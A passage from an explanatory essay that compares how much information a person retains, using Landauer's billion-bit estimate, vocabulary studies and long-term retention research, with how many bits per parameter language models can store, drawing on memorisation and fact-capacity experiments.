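| Posture, by Paradromics' method | 465 | 93 billion | 1,700 times less |
| Behaviour | 10 | 2 billion | 80,000 times less |

The dispute over movement matters little here because even if people used a thousand times as much information as Zheng and Meister estimate, the total would be one-eightieth the size of the text corpus.

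But the bottom row compares what a person uses with what a model is exposed to, and machines also discard most of their input. Zheng and Meister mention AlexNet, an early image-recognition network that learned to sort about a million photographs into 1,000 categories. Each photograph contained 1.2 million bits, but specifying its category took only ten bits.

Language is also a small part of a child's sensory input. At a constant rate, the earlier estimate of 210 million words by age 18 implies about 140 million by age 12. At one bit per character, those words contain roughly 0.8 billion bits. The optic nerves have carried about three million times as much by that age. But people can act on only ten bits a second, and at that rate the same words would make up more than a third of everything the child could have used.

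### Blind and deafblind people

In a comment on the LessWrong post, Steven Byrnes argues that abundant sensory data cannot be central to an account of human intelligence, because deafblind people and people born blind are about as capable as anyone else except where the missing sense is directly relevant. He adds that any chart comparing children with models should include blind and deafblind people.

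It is uncertain how much input they are missing. Byrnes recalled that vision makes up more than 99% of the total, but said he had not checked. Xie and Alanwar cite estimates from the 1980s of 10 million bits a second for vision, a million for touch, 100,000 each for hearing and smell, and 1,000 for taste. By those figures, vision accounts for about 90%. A person with neither sight nor hearing would still take in 1.1 million bits a second, or 220 trillion by the age of 12, slightly more than the text corpus contains. One could therefore reply to Byrnes that touch alone supplies plenty of data, but that relies on the 1980s figure, and Xie and Alanwar found no modern estimate for touch as a whole.

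Touch can also convey some of what the eyes normally would. In one experiment, blind people learned to see, in a limited way, with a device that projected a camera's image onto the skin of their backs.

Language supplies much of the rest, because it brings a blind person the experience of people who can see. Adults born blind largely agree with sighted adults about the shape, size and texture of animals. They differ most on colour, but they understand equally well why objects have the colours they do. This reply defends LeCun's position but also weakens it, because if talk can teach a blind person what a zebra looks like, text should be able to teach a model something similar. Xie and Alanwar cite a text-trained model that recovered part of the same knowledge. They maintain that a difference remains, because a blind person has touched animals and can connect the words to that experience,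 whereas a model trained only on text has to infer what each word refers to from the words around it.

The evidence from deafness also concerns access to language more than the number of bits. Deaf people who sign use the same language areas of the brain as hearing people who speak. In Nicaragua, deaf children at a newly expanded school turned their improvised home signs into a full language within two generations of pupils. Adults who had learned only its early, simpler form did worse on tests of understanding that someone else can hold a false belief. They had normal sight, which carries megabits per second, but lacked a richer form of language, which carries a few dozen bits per second at most.

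A blind or deafblind child can also act, which a model cannot do during text-only pretraining. Jiang describes how someone learning to ride a bicycle repeatedly makes an error, feels it and corrects it. Two learners who receive the same number of bits could learn very different amounts if only one of them can choose what to touch next. This seems to be the strongest reply to Byrnes, but making it means abandoning the argument from quantity. Blind and deafblind people show that nobody needs the petabyte in LeCun's estimate, but since none of them learned from text alone, they don't show that text is enough.

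### Images and video in model training

LeCun's comparison also leaves out the non-text data that models take in. Many current models accept images, and some accept sound and video. Most of them convert this data into tokens and process it alongside the text. Developers disclose little about how much of it they use, and even Meta's totals for Llama 4 do not separate images from text.

High-definition streaming uses about 5 million bits a second, according to The New York Times (2024), or 8 million for a high-quality YouTube video, according to Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*. At those rates, the 2,400 trillion bits that a 12-year-old's optic nerves have carried would fill between 80,000 and 130,000 hours of video. That is more than the 56,000 hours the child has been awake, but it is not much for an AI developer. Dreamer 4, a 2025 program that learned to find diamonds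 in the video game Minecraft, trained on about 2,500 hours of recorded play, and some earlier Minecraft programs used roughly 250,000 hours. A developer could therefore match a child's visual exposure in bits, although video of one game is much less varied than what a child sees.

A model trained on images will not necessarily use them. Xie and Alanwar tested six models that handle both images and text on tasks where the image and the text conflicted. An ideal observer would rely more on whichever source was more reliable. The models shifted toward the more reliable source, but only by 11 to 82% of the ideal amount, and many of their answers copied the text.

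## How much a person retains

Researchers can't read memories directly from the brain, so they infer how much people retain from scores on memory tests. They calculate how many bits of memory a person would need to achieve those scores, then scale the result up to a lifetime. The best-known estimate is about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, and a compact disc holds several times that much.

### Landauer's billion bits

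In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in several ways how much information a person retains. For some estimates, he used measured rates at which long-term memory gains and loses information. For others, he took a task that depends on memory and calculated how much people must have stored to perform it as well as they do. The results ranged around 10<sup>9</sup> bits.

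To measure the gains, Landauer reanalysed experiments, some of them his own, in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, sentences, nonsense syllables and short passages of music. The experimenters tested them between a few minutes and several days later, often with true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, so that even a vague memory would show. In many experiments, people who had never encountered the material took the same test, and subtracting their score removed the answers that an intelligent person could guess. Landauer converted the remainder to bits and divided by the study time. According to the computer scientist Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, the result was close to two bits a second for every kind of material.

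Ordinary reading supplies about 22 bits a second, by the estimate given earlier, so a reader who retains two of them keeps roughly a tenth. At 16 waking hours a day for 70 years, two bits a second adds up to:

2 × 16 × 3,600 × 365 × 70 ≈ 2.9 billion bits

Merkle estimates that a person retains somewhat over a billion bits in a lifetime, or a few hundred megabytes. At the same rate, a person would retain about 760 million bits by age 18.

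This multiplication assumes that people remember for life whatever they still remember after the first few days, so Landauer also needed rates of loss. The table shows how much these rates matter, using made-up times for a person to lose half of any stored material.

| Time in which half the material disappears | Bits held at age 70 |
|---|---|
| Never | 2.9 billion |
| 20 years | 1.1 billion |
| 5 years | 300 million |
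| 1 year | 61 million |

A person who forgets half of what they know every 20 years ends up with about a billion bits. Much faster forgetting would leave far less, and researchers cannot distinguish the two rates with experiments that last a few days.

### From test scores to bits

Landauer's way of working out what a task demands is clearest with pictures. In an experiment published in 1967, Roger Shepard showed people 612 pictures for about six seconds each. He then showed them pairs of pictures, one old and one new, and they picked the old one 98% of the time. Standing, a psychologist who later ran a much larger version of the experiment, notes that people scored 90% on a similar test with single words and 88% with short sentences. A week later, Shepard's participants still chose correctly 90% of the time.

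Landauer imagined that the brain files each picture under a random code of *b* bits. A new picture looks familiar only if its code happens to match one of the *N* codes already on file, which happens with a probability of about *N*/2<sup>b</sup>. The person then has two familiar pictures to choose from and guesses wrong half the time:

error ≈ ½ × N / 2<sup>b</sup>

With 612 pictures and an error of 2%, *b* is about 14 bits a picture. The 90% score a week later gives 11 to 12 bits. Landauer's range was 10 to 14. Fourteen bits in six seconds is 2.3 bits a second, which leads to the same lifetime total as the measured intake. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the measured intake was also partly based on picture experiments.

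Larger experiments give similar estimates. Standing showed people 10,000 pictures, and they later picked the one they had seen in 83% of pairs, which implies 14 to 15 bits per picture. In 2008, Timothy Brady and colleagues showed people 2,500 objects for three seconds each. Participants scored 92% when the new picture showed a different kind of object, 88% when it showed another example of the same kind, and 87% when it showed the same object in a different state or position. Brady's team estimated 13.8 bits per picture from these results.

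But 13.8 bits in three seconds is nearly five bits a second, more than twice Landauer's rate. The participants stored a code of the same length in half of Shepard's six seconds, so the rate depends partly on how long the experimenter shows each picture.

The random code also uses more bits than the test requires. A memory that only has to judge whether a picture is familiar, and can be wrong about 4% of new ones, needs in principle only log₂(1/0.04), or 4.6 bits per picture. So we can't conclude from Shepard's scores alone that people stored 14 bits per picture. But Brady's participants could also tell similar objects apart, and they surely knew things about the pictures that nobody tested.

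Landauer also estimated how many words Stanford students knew, based on a study in which they went through a dictionary. He put the sound of each word at 30 to 50 bits. The sounds of 40,000 words would therefore take up at most 2 million bits, or 0.2% of a billion.

Two years later, the journal that had published the estimate printed a critique, Hunter's *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities* (1988). Landauer limited his claim in the title of his reply, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988). A billion bits is thus an estimate of what people have learned and can use, not of how much a brain could hold or what it needs in order to think. Landauer had already speculated in 1986 that people retrieve facts so flexibly because their brains have far more hardware than they need to store the information.

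### A language in 1.5 megabytes

Researchers can count the parts of a language more easily than they can itemise a lifetime's memories. In *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) estimated how much an English speaker has to learn about each part by subtracting the learner's uncertainty after learning from the uncertainty before it, both measured in bits.

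| What the speaker learns | Calculation for the best guess | Best guess (bits) | Range (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 50 sounds × 15 bits | 750 | 375 to 1,500 |
| Forms of words | 40,000 words × 10 bits | 400,000 | 200,000 to 640,000 |
| Meanings of words | 40,000 words × 300 dimensions × 1 bit | 12 million | 554,000 to 40 million |
| Frequencies of words | 40,000 words × 2 bits | 80,000 | 40,000 to 120,000 |
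| Grammar | Structure of 111 sentences | 697 | 134 to 1,394 |
| Total | | 12.5 million | 0.8 to 40.8 million |

The figure for word forms relies on the same principle as Shannon's guessing game. Specifying a word takes 43 bits if one knows only how common each sound is, but 16 if one predicts each sound from those just before it. Mollica and Piantadosi assumed that better prediction would reduce this to about ten. To estimate what people know about word frequency, they asked 251 people which of two words was more common. The participants were right 76.6% of the time, roughly as if they sorted words into four levels of frequency, which takes two bits per word.

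Meanings make up 96% of the total, and the estimate for them rests on the weakest assumptions. Mollica and Piantadosi treat each meaning as a small, fuzzy region in a space of possible meanings. Someone who learns the word "accordion" narrows the whole space down to one region, though they may not be sure whether the word covers concertinas. To estimate the amount of narrowing, Mollica and Piantadosi compared distances between 10,000 nouns in WordNet, a database of related words, and got 0.5 to 2 bits per dimension. They assumed 300 dimensions, based on earlier computer models of meaning that used between 100 and 500. They acknowledge that there is no accepted theory of what a meaning consists of.

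Their formula for many dimensions also contains an error. Narrowing a bell curve from a standard deviation of *R* to one of *r* yields log₂(*R*/*r*) bits per dimension. Their formula for a single dimension agrees with this, but the one for many dimensions leaves out a square and gives half as much. Correcting it raises their best guess to about 24.5 million bits, or three megabytes. This is still within their range, and they claim only the right order of magnitude.

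The low estimate for meanings replaces the clouds with the assumption that the child already has 40,000 concepts and only has to learn which word goes with which concept. There are 40,000 factorial possible pairings, and choosing one takes log₂(40,000!), or 554,000 bits. Even on this estimate, meanings account for 70% of the total. The conclusion that word meanings make up most of the total is therefore much safer than the figure of 1.5 megabytes.

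Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate for grammar is surprisingly small, at 697 bits. They took 111 example sentences from a textbook and counted the possible ways of grouping the words in each. "Bill met John" has two possible groupings, so choosing the right one takes one bit, while an 11-word sentence has 16,796 and takes 14 bits. The total covers only this grouping. Speakers also know which verbs need an object and which endings agree, but this knowledge is either included in the estimate for words or left out. Mollica and Piantadosi also leave out intonation, accents, the conventions of conversation and the knowledge of which words tend to follow each other. The last is a large omission in a comparison with language models, which are trained on exactly that.

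Their best guess implies that a child retains about 1,900 bits of language every day for 18 years. At Landauer's rate of two bits a second, a person retains 115,000 bits of information of all kinds in a day. If both estimates are right, knowledge of a native language is less than 2% of what an 18-year-old has stored.

### Words and chess patterns

The 40,000 words in this calculation are consistent with a large study of vocabulary. *How Many Words Do We Know?* (Brysbaert, Stevens and colleagues, 2016) reports on an online test that 221,268 people took. Each person saw 67 real words and 33 invented ones and ticked those they knew. To correct for bluffing, the score was the percentage of real words ticked minus the percentage of invented words ticked. Someone who ticked 50 real words and one invented word scored 71.6%.

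The median American 20-year-old knew 68% of the 61,800 words on the full list, or 42,000. The lowest-scoring 5% knew about 27,000 or fewer, and the highest-scoring 5% knew about 52,000 or more. The median 60-year-old knew 48,200, a difference of about one word every two days over 40 years. Scores rose with age until about 70, which suggests that people rarely forget words altogether.

These figures count dictionary headwords, so "display" and "displayed" are one word, but "nominate" and "nominee" are two. Grouping related words into families leaves 11,100 families for the median 20-year-old. Using that number in Mollica and Piantadosi's calculation lowers the total from 12.5 million bits to about 3.5 million, although people must also learn some of the differences within a family.

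Estimates also depend on the word list. *Prevalence norms for 40,777 Catalan words* reports about 22,000 known words at age 18 and 28,000 at 75, but its list was a third shorter than the English one, so these figures don't show that Catalans know fewer words. An American study from 1946 estimated 215,000 words because it sampled an unabridged dictionary with entries for names, inflections and compounds.

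Brysbaert and colleagues also caution that knowing a word in their test can mean only knowing that it exists. They estimate that people can use fewer than half of the words they understand. Their list leaves out names, and they think people know thousands or tens of thousands of those.

In 1973, Herbert Simon and Kevin Gilmartin estimated that a chess master recognises between 10,000 and 100,000 patterns of pieces. They wrote a program that rebuilt chess positions from a store of patterns, then extrapolated how many patterns it would need to rebuild positions as well as a master who had looked at the board for five seconds. Later writers usually quote a figure of 50,000.

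A chess master knows about as many patterns of pieces as a person knows words. There are 12 kinds of piece and 64 squares, so describing four pieces takes at most 38 bits, and 50,000 such patterns take about 2 million bits. This estimate leaves out what the master knows about each pattern, such as which move to make, just as the sound of a word leaves out its meaning.

### What survives of schooling

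Counts of words or patterns don't measure how long people keep knowledge they no longer use. Conway, Cohen and Stanhope (1991), in *On the Very Long-Term Retention of Knowledge Acquired Through Formal Education*, tested 373 people who had finished a one-year course in cognitive psychology at Britain's Open University between three months and more than ten years earlier. Open University students work almost entirely from the course texts, so the researchers knew what each person had studied. A control group that had not taken the course did no better than chance.

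In one test, the former students picked out the names of researchers from the course. The false names came from telephone directories and matched the real ones in length and first letter. In another test, they distinguished real concepts from plausible inventions such as "chronometric cycle". Memory for names and concepts declined for about three years, then held steady above chance for the rest of the period. The former students forgot names faster than concepts. Their memory for general facts and research methods did not decline between the shortest interval and the longest.

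*Do Students Remember What They Learn in School?*, an article from the American teachers' union AFT, puts students' recognition scores at 80% after three months and 65% after three years, where guessing would score 50%. If students either know an answer or guess, they knew 60% of the answers after three months and 30% after three years. By that measure, they lost half of what they knew at three months by the three-year mark, then very little over the next seven years.

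In a 1984 study, Harry Bahrick found a similar curve over a much longer time. He tested people who had learned Spanish at school up to 50 years before and had hardly practised it since. Their knowledge fell for about six years, remained stable until about 35 years after the course and then declined again. People who had taken more courses and earned high grades still scored 80% on some of the tests after 50 years. Bahrick called the knowledge that lasted the "permastore".

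The psychologist Ulric Neisser objected that people might keep only a general outline of a subject and work out the details during the test. Conway and colleagues' results partly support him, since names, which are hard to work out from an outline, faded faster. But the former students still did better than chance on names after ten years. They couldn't have used an outline of cognitive psychology to work out which of two ordinary surnames belonged to a researcher, so they must have kept some isolated facts as well.

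Both studies compare different people at different intervals instead of following the same people for decades, so the groups may have differed from the start. Of the former psychology students Conway and colleagues contacted by post, 44% replied, and those who remembered nothing may have been less willing to take part. People forget other kinds of material at different rates. Thalheimer (2010), in *How Much Do People Forget*, collected experiments in which people forgot between 0% and 94% of what they had learned.

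These curves help to correct the loss table above. People lose much of their knowledge in the first few years after learning it, but the rest can last for decades. An estimate based on tests after a few days therefore counts a lot of material that people will forget within three to six years. Applying that early rate of loss to a whole life would be just as wrong.

### Counting synapses

Some much larger figures for human memory come from anatomy. The brain has between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and learning changes their strength. In 2015, Thomas Bartol and colleagues measured synapses in a small piece of a rat's hippocampus, a region important for memory. They looked for places where one nerve fibre connected twice to the same branch of another cell. Two such synapses have had the same history of signals, so they should be the same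 size. The paired synapses differed so little that the researchers concluded that synapses come in about 26 distinguishable sizes. A synapse with 26 possible sizes could store log₂ 26, or about 4.7, bits.

If human synapses are similar, a brain could hold between 6 and 600 terabytes, roughly 50,000 to 5 million times Landauer's estimate. An even larger figure that is sometimes cited, 10<sup>20</sup> bits, comes from John von Neumann's 1958 book *The Computer and the Brain*. But von Neumann counted all the nerve impulses in a lifetime rather than what the brain stores.

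The synapse count measures the most the brain could store, which assumes that every synapse varies independently and uses all 26 sizes equally often. Merkle points out that the brain is highly redundant and that a synapse may exist without contributing to memory. Many synapses help control breathing, steady the eyes or process sound, and genes and chance determine much of the wiring before a person learns anything. The brain may also spread one memory over many synapses, so that the memory survives if a few cells die.

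The parameter file of OLMo 2 1B took up as much disk space before training, when the numbers in it were random, as it did afterwards. Comparing synapses with the size of such a file is therefore a comparison of storage capacity. Landauer's estimate of how much a person retains should be compared with how much a model has learned.

### How far the billion could be wrong

Landauer's experiments used material that people can recognise or report. Merkle notes that Landauer did not measure how many bits a person acquires in learning to ride a bicycle. Tests of words and pictures also don't measure a musician's touch or a doctor's skill at reading X-rays.

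Maxcey, Shiffrin and colleagues (2021), in *Two case studies of very long-term retention*, describe knowledge that an ordinary memory test would probably miss. Richard Atkinson, one of two researchers who served as subjects, had memorised lists of adjectives for his doctoral experiments in 1954. After 67 years, he relearned some of the words in their original order and others in a scrambled order. He correctly anticipated an average of 2.9 words in the original order and 1.6 in the scrambled one, although he did not recognise any of the words as coming from his old lists. Maxcey and colleagues call this result anecdotal, since one person's scores could differ that much by chance.

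The stronger case is that of Denis Cousineau, who spent 74 hour-long sessions in the late 1990s learning to spot unfamiliar symbols on a screen. When he tried again 22 years later, each extra symbol slowed him down about as little as it had at the end of his training. He had to learn the search afresh with new symbols, so he had retained something specific to the old ones. It's not clear how to convert such a skill into bits.

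Although these omissions make the estimate of a billion bits too low, other assumptions make it too high. People pay attention in memory experiments, but they spend much of an ordinary day in familiar rooms and routines that offer little to learn. A person who learned two bits a second for only four hours a day, and lost half of the material every 20 years, would retain about 280 million bits at age 70. If they lost half every five years, they would retain about 75 million.

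Another check is to convert the total back into text. At one bit per character, a billion bits would hold about 180 million words verbatim, the equivalent of 1,800 long books and nearly every word a person meets by the age of 18. Nobody can recite anything close to this much text, so a billion bits is plausible only if most of it consists of faces, places, events, melodies and the meanings of words.

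Knowledge of one language, at 10 to 25 million bits, is a rough floor, since people clearly know much else. If people never forgot any of the ten bits a second at which they act, they would retain 15 billion bits in 70 years, which can serve as a ceiling. This ceiling would be too low if the unconscious control of movement uses much separately learned information, as some critics of the ten-bit limit might argue. For knowledge that people can recognise or report, a reasonable range is 100 million to 10 billion bits, with Landauer's figure in the middle.

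## How much a model's parameters can store

Storage is easier to measure in a model than in a person because an experimenter can choose all of the model's training data. The experimenter can write a text that contains a known number of bits, train a new model only on that text, and work out how many of those bits its parameters store. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter in experiments with invented facts and about 3.6 in experiments with random strings.

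### Invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of people who do not exist. A program picked each person's birth date, birth city, university, main subject and employer at random from fixed lists. A sixth fact, the city where the person worked, followed from the employer. Because the choices were random, the amount of information is known exactly. There were 263 employers, for example, so specifying one takes log₂ 263, or about eight bits. With 67,200 birth dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects and two pronouns, the total is:

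log₂(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 × 2) ≈ 47.6 bits per person

The name adds a few more bits. A set of 20 million invented people therefore contains about a billion bits, the same as Landauer's estimate for a human memory.

The program put each fact into one of 50 sentence patterns and varied the order, so the same facts appeared in many wordings. After training, Allen-Zhu and Li measured how uncertain each model still was about every fact. If a model gives the right employer a probability of one half, one bit of uncertainty remains, so it has learned about seven bits of the eight. They did not count words that carry no information about the person, such as "she had a professional role at". They divided the total number of bits learned by the number of parameters to get the model's storage capacity in bits per parameter.

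The models had between 1 million and 500 million parameters and resembled GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter whatever their size, and none stored more than 2.3. Making the models deeper or wider without changing the number of parameters made no difference to how much they stored. Rounding each parameter from 16 bits to 8 after training reduced capacity by almost nothing, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

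The models could also answer questions about most of what they had stored. Allen-Zhu and Li trained them further on questions about half of the people, such as when someone was born, then asked the same questions about the other half. Only models filled to the limit did noticeably worse at answering questions than at completing the original sentences, by a factor of about 1.2. This result depended on the varied wording in the training data. Allen-Zhu and Li had found earlier that models that saw only one fixed biography of each person could recite it but answered almost no questions about it.

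### Repetition and junk text

With 100 presentations instead of 1,000, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. A single pass through a large collection of web pages might present a famous fact, such as the capital of the United States, a million times, but the founding date of a small town might appear on only a handful of pages.

Irrelevant text can reduce how much a model stores by a larger factor. In another experiment, seven-eighths of the training tokens described people from a separate population of 100 million, each of whom appeared too rarely for a model to learn anything about them. When the useful facts appeared 100 times, the models stored one-twentieth as much of them as models trained without the irrelevant text. The reduction fell to a factor of 3 when the useful facts appeared 300 times, and to a factor of 1.3 when they appeared 1,000 times.

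When the other seven-eighths of the text described the same 1,000 people over and over, it did not reduce how well the models learned the useful facts. Starting each useful biography with a special token, comparable to a website's name at the top of a page, cut the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Real web pages are neither random facts about strangers nor copies of a few biographies. The loss in a commercial model could therefore be anywhere from none to a factor of 20, so the figure of two bits per parameter describes what a model can store under good conditions.

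### Random strings

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on strings of 64 random tokens instead of sentences. They chose each token from a list of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits of information and each string carried 704 bits. Because no string contained any clue to another, a model could predict the strings better than chance only by storing them.

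Morris and colleagues measured how much a model had stored by calculating how many bits its predictions would save in encoding the strings. They repeated the experiment with more strings until the total stopped rising. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, or 3.65 bits per parameter. Across 16 models of different shapes, the average was 3.51, with individual results between 2.9 and 3.9. A line fitted to capacity against size gives 3.64 bits per parameter. Training at 32-bit precision instead of 16-bit doubled the size of the parameter file but raised the average only to 3.83.

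The difference between 2 bits and 3.6 comes partly from what each experiment counts. Every bit of a random string counted toward the total, but the models trained on biographies also used some of their space to learn sentence patterns and the names of the possible universities and employers, which didn't count.

Repetition probably matters too. Morris and colleagues trained each model for a million steps on 2,048 strings at a time, or two billion presentations in all. The 6.86-million-parameter model had room for about 36,000 strings, so in a set of that size each string would have appeared more than 50,000 times, compared with 1,000 times for each biography. When Morris and colleagues trained one model on 8 million strings, each appeared only about 250 times, and the model stored just over half as much as it did from smaller sets. Allen-Zhu and Li thought that training beyond 1,000 presentations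 might not help, but their main experiments stopped there.

The tasks also differ. A model can recite a random string one token after another, but it has to find a fact from a person's name, even when the wording is new. The 2-bit figure is better for comparison with Landauer's estimate, which covers what people can use, while the higher rate is better for estimating how much text of any kind a model could hold. Applying either rate to a leading model is a long extrapolation, because a model with a trillion parameters is 2,000 times the size of the largest one in the biography experiments and 50,000 times the size of the largest one trained on random strings.

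### Memorising and generalising

Real text is full of patterns, so a model may be able to produce a passage it never stored. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training text that states the value of 2<sup>100</sup>. A model that can do the arithmetic will give the right answer whether or not it has seen that text.

They therefore divide the information a model holds into two parts. Generalisation is what it has learned about the process that produced the data, such as the rules of English or of multiplication. Unintended memorisation is what it holds about one particular set of data beyond that. To measure it, they use a second model, called the reference, to represent the general patterns:

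memorisation = bits to encode the text using the reference − bits to encode it using both models

If the reference model alone needs 200 bits to encode a paragraph and the two models together need 150, the trained model has memorised 50 bits of that paragraph. If adding the trained model doesn't reduce the number of bits needed, it has memorised none of the paragraph, however well it predicts the text.

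Morris and colleagues then trained models on web pages, after removing duplicates. With little text, the models memorised nearly everything. As the amount of text approached their capacity, their predictions of pages outside the training set got worse. Once it exceeded their capacity, these predictions improved rapidly. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room to store each passage separately has to keep information that several passages share, which also helps it predict new text. In the largest experiments, the models could complete passages from their training data only about as often as passages outside it.

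Memorisation declined more for some passages than for others. The passages that one model memorised best contained rare words, and 17 of the top 20 included text in languages other than English, although the training text was mostly English. Given a single token, the model could reproduce an entire Japanese passage. A model trained on far more text than it can store may therefore still reproduce unusual passages, so a few such examples do not show that it has stored most of its training text.

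### How much of a corpus fits

Current models are trained on far more text than their parameters can store. At four bits per token, the rate used earlier, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens contains about 60 trillion bits. The table shows the most that models of two sizes could hold if they stored only the wording of that text.

| Parameters | At 2 bits per parameter | At 3.6 bits per parameter | Share of the corpus |
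|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 billion bits | 25 billion bits | 0.02 to 0.04% |
| 1 trillion | 2 trillion bits | 3.6 trillion bits | 3 to 6% |

Morris and colleagues put a 15-trillion-token corpus at about 7 terabytes "on disk", or 56 trillion bits. As plain text it would take about 70 terabytes, so their figure seems to describe the corpus after very good compression. Their figure is close to the estimate of 60 trillion bits.

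Even if 90% of those 60 trillion bits were repetition, the remaining 6 trillion would be more than a trillion-parameter model could hold, so the model cannot have stored most of the text verbatim.

The facts in a text take up much less room than its wording. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain 20.5 billion words but fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, so a 7-billion-parameter model could store all of it. At one bit per character, the full text would take up more than 110 billion bits, so their claim depends on facts making up less than an eighth of the information. That is plausible, but nobody has counted the facts. One of the invented biographies contains 47.6 bits in 54 words, and 20.5 billion words as dense as that would contain 18 billion bits, about 4 billion more than the model could store.

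### Memorising Wikidata

Real facts also take up space in proportion to their number, but perhaps more space per fact. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, trained models with up to 500 million parameters on a commercial table of ten million companies, with fields such as founding date and legal representative. A fact counted as memorised only if the model produced the exact value. They defined a model's capacity as the largest number of facts it could be trained on and still reproduce 95% of them.

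Capacity rose linearly with the number of parameters, and a line fitted to the smaller models correctly predicted the capacity of a model eight times larger. As with the biographies, the models needed repetition. They memorised almost nothing accurately in fewer than 35 passes through the data, and capacity kept rising until about 1,000 passes.

Lu and colleagues found the same straight line with Wikidata, a public database of about 15 billion statements, each linking a thing, a property and a value. From this line, they estimated that memorising all of Wikidata would take 100 passes and a trillion parameters, or 67 per statement. After 100 presentations, the models in the biography experiments needed only about eight parameters to store someone's employer. Part of the difference may be that many Wikidata values are names or long codes, which contain more than eight bits. The estimate also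 relies on extending the line to a model more than 2,000 times larger than any they trained.

Models use some of their capacity to store the same information twice. Lu and colleagues trained models to name a company's legal representative and to name the company from the representative. This took as much capacity as learning the two kinds of fact about different companies. They got the same result when they added the difference between two companies' longitudes, which can be calculated from the two longitudes. Only closely related facts about the same company, such as its type and the code for that type, were easier to memorise together. A count of stored bits can therefore exaggerate how many different things a model knows. Separate storage may also help explain why the models that Calderon and colleagues tested on Wikipedia facts had more trouble with reversed questions.

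### Estimating the size of closed models

If the number of facts a model can hold depends on its size, one can try to infer its size from the facts it knows. Most developers of closed models do not publish parameter counts, so Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models on obscure facts that could not be worked out by reasoning, such as when a little-known museum was founded, or a computer scientist's research field and one paper or system associated with them.

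Li began with 1,400 questions at seven levels of difficulty, using six models of increasing size to set the levels. The fourth level, for example, contains questions that a model with 235 billion parameters answered correctly and one with 32 billion did not. After removing 89 faulty or ambiguous questions, he compared the average scores of 93 open models with their known sizes, which ranged from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. He fitted a line of this form:

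score = 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters) + constant

A model with ten times as many parameters typically scored 16 percentage points higher. Size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.910).

To test the method, Li predicted the size of each open model from a line fitted to the other 92. The typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.48, and 72% were within a factor of two. Some were much further off, such as about 490 billion parameters for an Nvidia model that has 70 billion, and about 18 billion for Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion. Li's 90% interval for a new model extends a factor of 3.2 in either direction. He estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval from 1.5 trillion to 15.1 trillion.

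The first version of the paper estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. In the LessWrong post *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran the analysis and found two serious problems. That version subtracted marks for wrong answers, but Li's code raised any negative total for a difficulty level to zero, contrary to the paper's description. This raised the scores of small models most, because they guess wrongly more often, and inflated the size estimates for the largest models. Sturb and LawrenceC also judged 131 of the questions ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion, with an interval from 0.26 trillion to 8.3 trillion, but they warned against relying on the new estimate too.

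Li accepted the criticism in a reply below the post. He said that his AI agents had generated the paper, code and data in about four days, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised version no longer subtracts marks for wrong answers, so the disputed step has no effect. But a model that refuses to answer now scores the same as one that doesn't know, and a lucky guess counts in full. The estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus fall from 892 billion parameters for version 4.5 to 236 billion for version 4.8, which Li attributes to more frequent refusals rather than a smaller model. The line is also least certain above a trillion parameters, where many of the leading closed models seem to lie, because very few open models are that large.

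Li's results about groups of open models are more convincing than his estimates for individual closed ones. Models from 2026 stored no more rare facts than 2023 models of the same size, and Sturb and LawrenceC could not overturn this result. Over the same period, scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, rose by about two percentage points a month among models of the same size. Developers have apparently found ways to get more reasoning out of each parameter but not to store more rare facts in it, as one would expect if storage capacity per parameter is roughly fixed.

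Estimates of capacity should count all of a mixture-of-experts model's parameters, even though the model uses only some of them for each token. Among the open models, Li found that the total number of parameters predicted such a model's score better than the number in use at any one time, although Sturb and LawrenceC considered the advantage modest. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, an ordinary model stored only 1.3 times as much as a mixture-of-experts model that had the same total but used less than 9% of its parameters at a time.

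### The comparison with a person

Landauer estimated that a person retains a billion bits, so a model with a capacity of n billion bits can store n times as much. The table shows capacities calculated from four of the measured rates.

| What the model stores | Bits per parameter | 7 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 3.6 | 25 times a person | 3,600 times |
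| Facts it met 1,000 times | 2 | 14 times | 2,000 times |
| Facts it met 100 times | 1 | 7 times | 1,000 times |
| Facts it met 100 times, among seven times as much junk | 0.05 | 0.35 times | 50 times |

The usual comparison uses the second row. At that rate, a 7-billion-parameter model can store up to 14 times what a person retains, and a trillion-parameter model up to 2,000 times. A model with 500 million parameters would match a person.

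People plausibly retain between 100 million and 10 billion bits, so every ratio in the table could be ten times higher or lower. That is enough to change whether the smaller model stores more than a person. A trillion-parameter model stores more even in the bottom row, where its 50 billion bits are five times the upper end of the human range.

These rates measure the most a model can store, whereas Landauer estimated what people have actually kept. None of the experiments counted the bits that a commercial model retains after training on ordinary text. Such a model may not reach its limit for facts, and its parameters also have to hold grammar, translation, programming and its other abilities. Comparing only the available space on both sides would favour the person. The synapse counts described earlier imply that a brain could hold between 6 and 600 terabytes, which is 3 to 300 times the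 2 terabytes that a trillion parameters take up when stored in 16 bits each.

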